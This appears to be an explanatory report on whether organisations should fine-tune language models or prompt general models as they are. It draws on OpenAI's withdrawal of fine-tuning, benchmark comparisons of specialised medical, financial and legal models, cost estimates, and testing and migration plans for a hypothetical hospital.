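Suppose a company sells a device that uses a language model to suggest drug doses. Its plan might allow retraining every three months on new records from the same kinds of ward. Before each release, the company would test the old and new versions on the same prompts and keep the old one if accuracy or refusals fell by more than an agreed amount. The plan would not cover replacing the base model, so the company would have to check whether doing so required a new submission.

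With such a plan, the number of training operations doesn't matter, so even a large run could pass if it did no harm. A small run that badly weakened refusals would fail, but only if the plan included a test of refusals. The clinical assistant might well have passed if the plan had tested only medical knowledge.

The approach also depends on one manufacturer controlling the device and knowing its purpose. The builder of a general-purpose model could not write a useful plan for thousands of customers whose data and aims it doesn't know. Preparing and reviewing a plan takes work, which is easier to justify for a dosing device than for every fine-tuned model on a public website.

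Article 43 of the AI Act has a narrower provision of the same kind for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider specified in advance and documented for the first conformity assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment.

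## OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning and the case for using the general model as it is

OpenAI is closing the service through which customers fine-tune its models. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there. On 2 July it closed training to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models they came from.

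For most customers, that will happen a few days later. In October OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both on 14 January 2027, along with their fine-tuned versions. The other models listed for fine-tuning in OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide were due to shut down on 23 October 2026. A model that a customer trains in the first days of January will therefore have less than two weeks of normal use, though OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running.

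OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. By the following year, thousands of organisations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API*.

### OpenAI's reason and other people's guesses

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained its decision to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that it was seeing fewer uses that require fine-tuning.

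Other explanations are guesses. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* suspected a shortage of computing power, and one in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* thought the company might want to save money. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant whom Sawers quotes, believes that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users.

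Demand may also have fallen partly because OpenAI did not offer its newer models for fine-tuning. The newest models it offered dated from April 2025, so by May 2026 a customer had to choose between fine-tuning a year-old model and prompting a much newer one. Many would choose the newer one even if fine-tuning it would have helped them.

### What prompts, documents and tools can supply

People who recommend using the general model as it is argue that general models have improved, that users can include whatever else a task needs in each request, and that keeping the weights fixed prevents forgetting and drift.

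The hospital could draft its discharge summaries this way. Its system prompt would describe the required format and include a few good summaries. For each patient, a search program would find relevant documents, such as the staff directory or a drug guideline, and add them to the prompt (this is called retrieval). The model would send dose calculations to a calculator. If Dr Okafor moved to another clinic, the hospital would edit the directory instead of retraining the model, and the next summary would use the new entry.

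In *FinVector-Market-4B*, Khaybullina (2026) measured how much of this a prompt can do. She fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 22,000 financial examples and compared it with the original on 600 test questions. The answers had to be in JSON, a format that other software can read. When the prompt didn't describe the format, none of the original model's answers were valid JSON. Adding a description raised the share to 91.3 per cent without any training. The table compares the two models when both had the description.

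| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 91.3% | 99.8% |
| Choosing the right tool | 100% | 100% |
| Judging the tone of central-bank statements | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| Writing a correct calculation | 48.0% | 82.7% |
| Answering questions about company reports | 14.7% | 40.0% |

The prompt was enough for choosing tools and nearly enough for the format, but fine-tuning helped a great deal with calculations and company reports. A better prompt might remove some of that advantage. Khaybullina turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning, and her prompts added a format description but no worked examples. Some test questions also came from the same company filings as training questions, which may have favoured the fine-tuned model.

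As claimed, a model whose weights are unchanged loses nothing, because the distance moved in the formula for forgetting is zero. But fine-tuning doesn't always cause much forgetting either. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), training a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on German law lowered its score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, only from 71.6 to 71.0. The hospital benefits from leaving the weights alone mainly because it doesn't have to find out how much damage its own training run has done.

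The general model may also be less general than its name suggests. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) argues that the large developers increasingly train their models for their own tools and for a few favoured uses, such as coding. A hospital whose software works differently from those tools could find such a model harder to steer.

### Medical models against general ones

In August 2024, a fine-tuned OpenAI model still led the public ranking for SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned by the company Cosine solved 43.8 per cent of the problems.

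A specialised medical model may beat the general model it was built from and still lose to a newer general model. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on up to 30 medical benchmarks and scored each model by its win rate, a weighted average of how often it beat the others. These are the results on questions with checkable answers.

| Original model | Medical version | Original's win rate | Medical version's win rate |
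|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Baichuan-M2 | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3 235B | Baichuan-M3 | 0.603 | 0.598 |

Three of the four medical versions beat their originals, although Baichuan-M2, unlike its original, had also learned to reason step by step. Qwen3 30B, a newer general model of about the same size, narrowly beat Baichuan-M2 with a score of 0.559. The best general model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.663.

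The medical models did better on open-ended tasks, such as answering patients' questions. Baichuan-M3 scored 0.568 on these, compared with 0.516 for the model it was built from, and only GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 beat it. *PsychiatryBench* (2025), however, found that MedGemma did worse on open-ended tasks. Its average in psychiatry was 78.5 per cent, close to the 80.2 per cent of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on management plans it scored 81.7 per cent, compared with 96.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

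Not every test shows a benefit from medical training. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) compared how well medical models and their general-purpose originals read scientific articles critically. Only one pair differed by more than chance could explain, and in that pair the general model, Qwen3-8B, did better than the medical one, II-Medical-8B.

In the best-known comparison, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone tested two products that doctors already use, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence, against three general models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the general models did better on 500 benchmark questions and on 100 questions based on doctors' real queries, for which physicians judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

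Both companies objected. The benchmark answers may have been in the general models' training data, and UpToDate called the sample of real queries limited and impossible to reproduce. OpenEvidence also accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, which Oermann rejects. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence was better, but OpenEvidence had helped collect the data and paid the physicians who judged the answers. Neither study measured what happened to patients. Both compared whole products, so they can't show what fine-tuning contributed.

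### Finance and law

In finance, the choice of base model has mattered more than specialised training. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find errors in 973 financial documents. It scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of errors a model finds with the share of its error reports that are correct.

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
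| Qwen2.5-7B, the general original | 9.85 |
| Fin-R1, a financial model | 3.19 |
| Dianjin-R1-7B, a financial version of Qwen2.5-7B | 15.81 |
| Qwen3-8B, a newer general model, without step-by-step reasoning | 17.44 |
| Qwen3-8B with step-by-step reasoning | 39.99 |

Financial training added about 6 points to Dianjin's score, while moving to the newer general model added 30. Most of that larger gain came from step-by-step reasoning, since Qwen3-8B without it did little better than Dianjin. The financial models had trained on related tasks, such as answering questions. A general model did improve when He and colleagues fine-tuned it on finding errors, so part of the lesson is that the training task has to match the job.

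*BizFinBench.v2* (2026) reports similar results. GPT-5 averaged 61.5 per cent on its financial tasks. The best specialised model averaged 35.7 per cent, 5.6 points below a general Qwen model of the same size.

Specialised models fare better in law, provided they are recent. In *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026), a model built for labour law averaged 0.68 across twelve tasks, compared with 0.61 for the best general model and 0.29 for the best earlier legal model. *LexRubric* (2026) found that leading general models beat most legal ones on open-ended questions. The exception was LegalOne-8B, which outscored several general models. Its developers started from Qwen3, a recent base model (*LegalOne*, 2026).

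A legal model that outperforms general models may do so on only some legal tasks. The best model developed in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) scored 0.689 on knowledge of statutes, compared with 0.644 for Gemini 3 Pro. The labour-law model did well on classification but was worse than the general models at extracting the parties' claims from a case. A law firm would need to know which of these tasks its lawyers wanted help with.

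The newest general models in these comparisons include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but OpenAI now directs its customers to GPT-6 models. Today's general models are therefore probably further ahead of the specialised ones in these tests. A developer could close some of that gap by repeating the specialised training on a newer base model, but would have to do so again with each generation.

### When fine-tuning still pays

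OpenAI's guide still lists reasons to fine-tune. A customer can train on more examples than fit in a prompt, send shorter prompts, keep sensitive examples out of requests, and make a small, fast model good at one job.

Shorter prompts can save a lot of money when a company sends millions of them. OpenAI reported in 2024 that the recruitment site Indeed had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain job recommendations and cut the tokens in its prompts by 80 per cent. Indeed went from sending fewer than a million messages a month to about 20 million.

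Suppose the hospital's prompt has 4,000 tokens of instructions and examples and 1,000 tokens of ward notes. If fine-tuning lets it cut the instructions and examples to 800 tokens, each request shrinks from 5,000 tokens to 1,800. Even if the fine-tuned model costs 50 per cent more per token, the input for each request costs as much as 2,700 tokens on the general model, a saving of 46 per cent. The hospital would save less if its provider discounted repeated prompt text. A hospital that writes fifty summaries a day might never recover the cost of preparing the data and testing the model.

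Training can be cheap. Khaybullina's run took about 33 minutes on one H100, a chip that Warner and colleagues price at $2 an hour, so it cost little more than a dollar. Training also partly makes up for a model's small size. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey, found that legal models with 7 to 14 billion parameters can match general models four or five times as large.

A small model can also protect privacy, because a hospital can run it on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. An unmodified model would be just as private, but one that small may not be good enough until the hospital fine-tunes it.

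Some skills are hard to put into words. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and trains it on whether people accept the suggestions. Arize's *The end of fine-tuning* reports that one round of this training led to 21 per cent fewer suggestions and a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. It would be difficult to write instructions for when a programmer would rather see no suggestion. But Cursor learns from more than 400 million requests a day, and few hospitals or law firms have a comparable amount of data.

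For a smaller organisation, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide suggests building a test, then training on about 50 well-made examples. If those make no difference, it advises rethinking the task or the prompt before collecting more examples.

### Where people still fine-tune

Other companies still sell fine-tuning. Sawers wrote in May 2026 that Google offered it for Gemini and Amazon for Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud, kept GPT-4o training open to existing customers after closing it to new ones. It plans to run their fine-tuned versions until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks longer than OpenAI, according to the Microsoft blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 will run for a year after training ends.

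Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, don't depend on such schedules. Arize notes that some services charge well under a dollar per million tokens to train them. OpenAI charged $25 per million to train GPT-4o when it introduced the option. Several of the specialised models compared above, including LegalOne-8B and Baichuan-M2, began as open Qwen models. Cognition, which makes coding agents, also built its SWE-1.5 model by further training an open model on a cluster of thousands of chips.

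### Testing a product built with prompts

A hospital that never changes the weights can rely more on the builder's tests of the model, but those tests don't cover the hospital's own prompt, documents and tools. In Khaybullina's experiment, adding a format description to the prompt raised the original model's share of valid answers from zero to 91 per cent. The fine-tuned model was also sensitive to its prompt. It correctly predicted the direction of market effects 96.4 per cent of the time with the kind of prompt it had trained on, but only 87.2 per cent of the time when she added the format description.

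Better components can also make a product worse. According to Sawers, GitHub moved its Copilot code reviewer to a shared set of tools in 2026, and the reviews initially got worse. Rewriting the instructions improved accuracy and cut costs by 20 per cent.

When a model follows instructions more closely, its users need to check what it reads more carefully. OpenAI cautions that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in files it can access, and recommends auditing those files. At the hospital, the model might follow an outdated rule about doses from an old template in a shared folder.

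The hospital can reuse the test plan designed for a fine-tuned assistant, leaving out the tests for forgetting, and should repeat the tests if the search program changes. It should keep the tests on its own systems, because OpenAI made its Evals platform, where customers could store and run such tests, read-only in October 2026 and scheduled it to close on 30 November.

### What a retired base model costs

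OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but its fine-tuning service, which is closing, doesn't support that model. A hospital with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 therefore has to turn what it taught the model into prompts and documents, or repeat the training on another company's model. Either way, it loses the money it spent on training, and its test results no longer apply because the underlying model has changed.

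It also has little time to move. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. OpenAI announced the January shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months ahead. The recommended replacement can also change during the move. In August 2026 OpenAI was directing GPT-5 users to GPT-5.6 Sol, and by November it was directing them to GPT-6.1 Sol.

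Users of unmodified models also have to adjust when a model is withdrawn. OpenAI had earlier restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT after withdrawing it, because some subscribers needed more time to move their work (OpenAI, 2026). But a prompt is easier to move to a new model than fine-tuned weights are. The hospital can try its old prompt on the new model the same afternoon and see which tests fail, whereas a LoRA adapter made for GPT-4.1 is useless without that model.

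If the hospital downloads an open-weight model, no provider can force it to switch, but the hospital has to maintain the model and decide when it is too old. Whichever option the hospital chooses, it still owns the five thousand pairs of ward notes and summaries. It can use some as examples in a prompt, some to train another model, and the rest to test the replacement.
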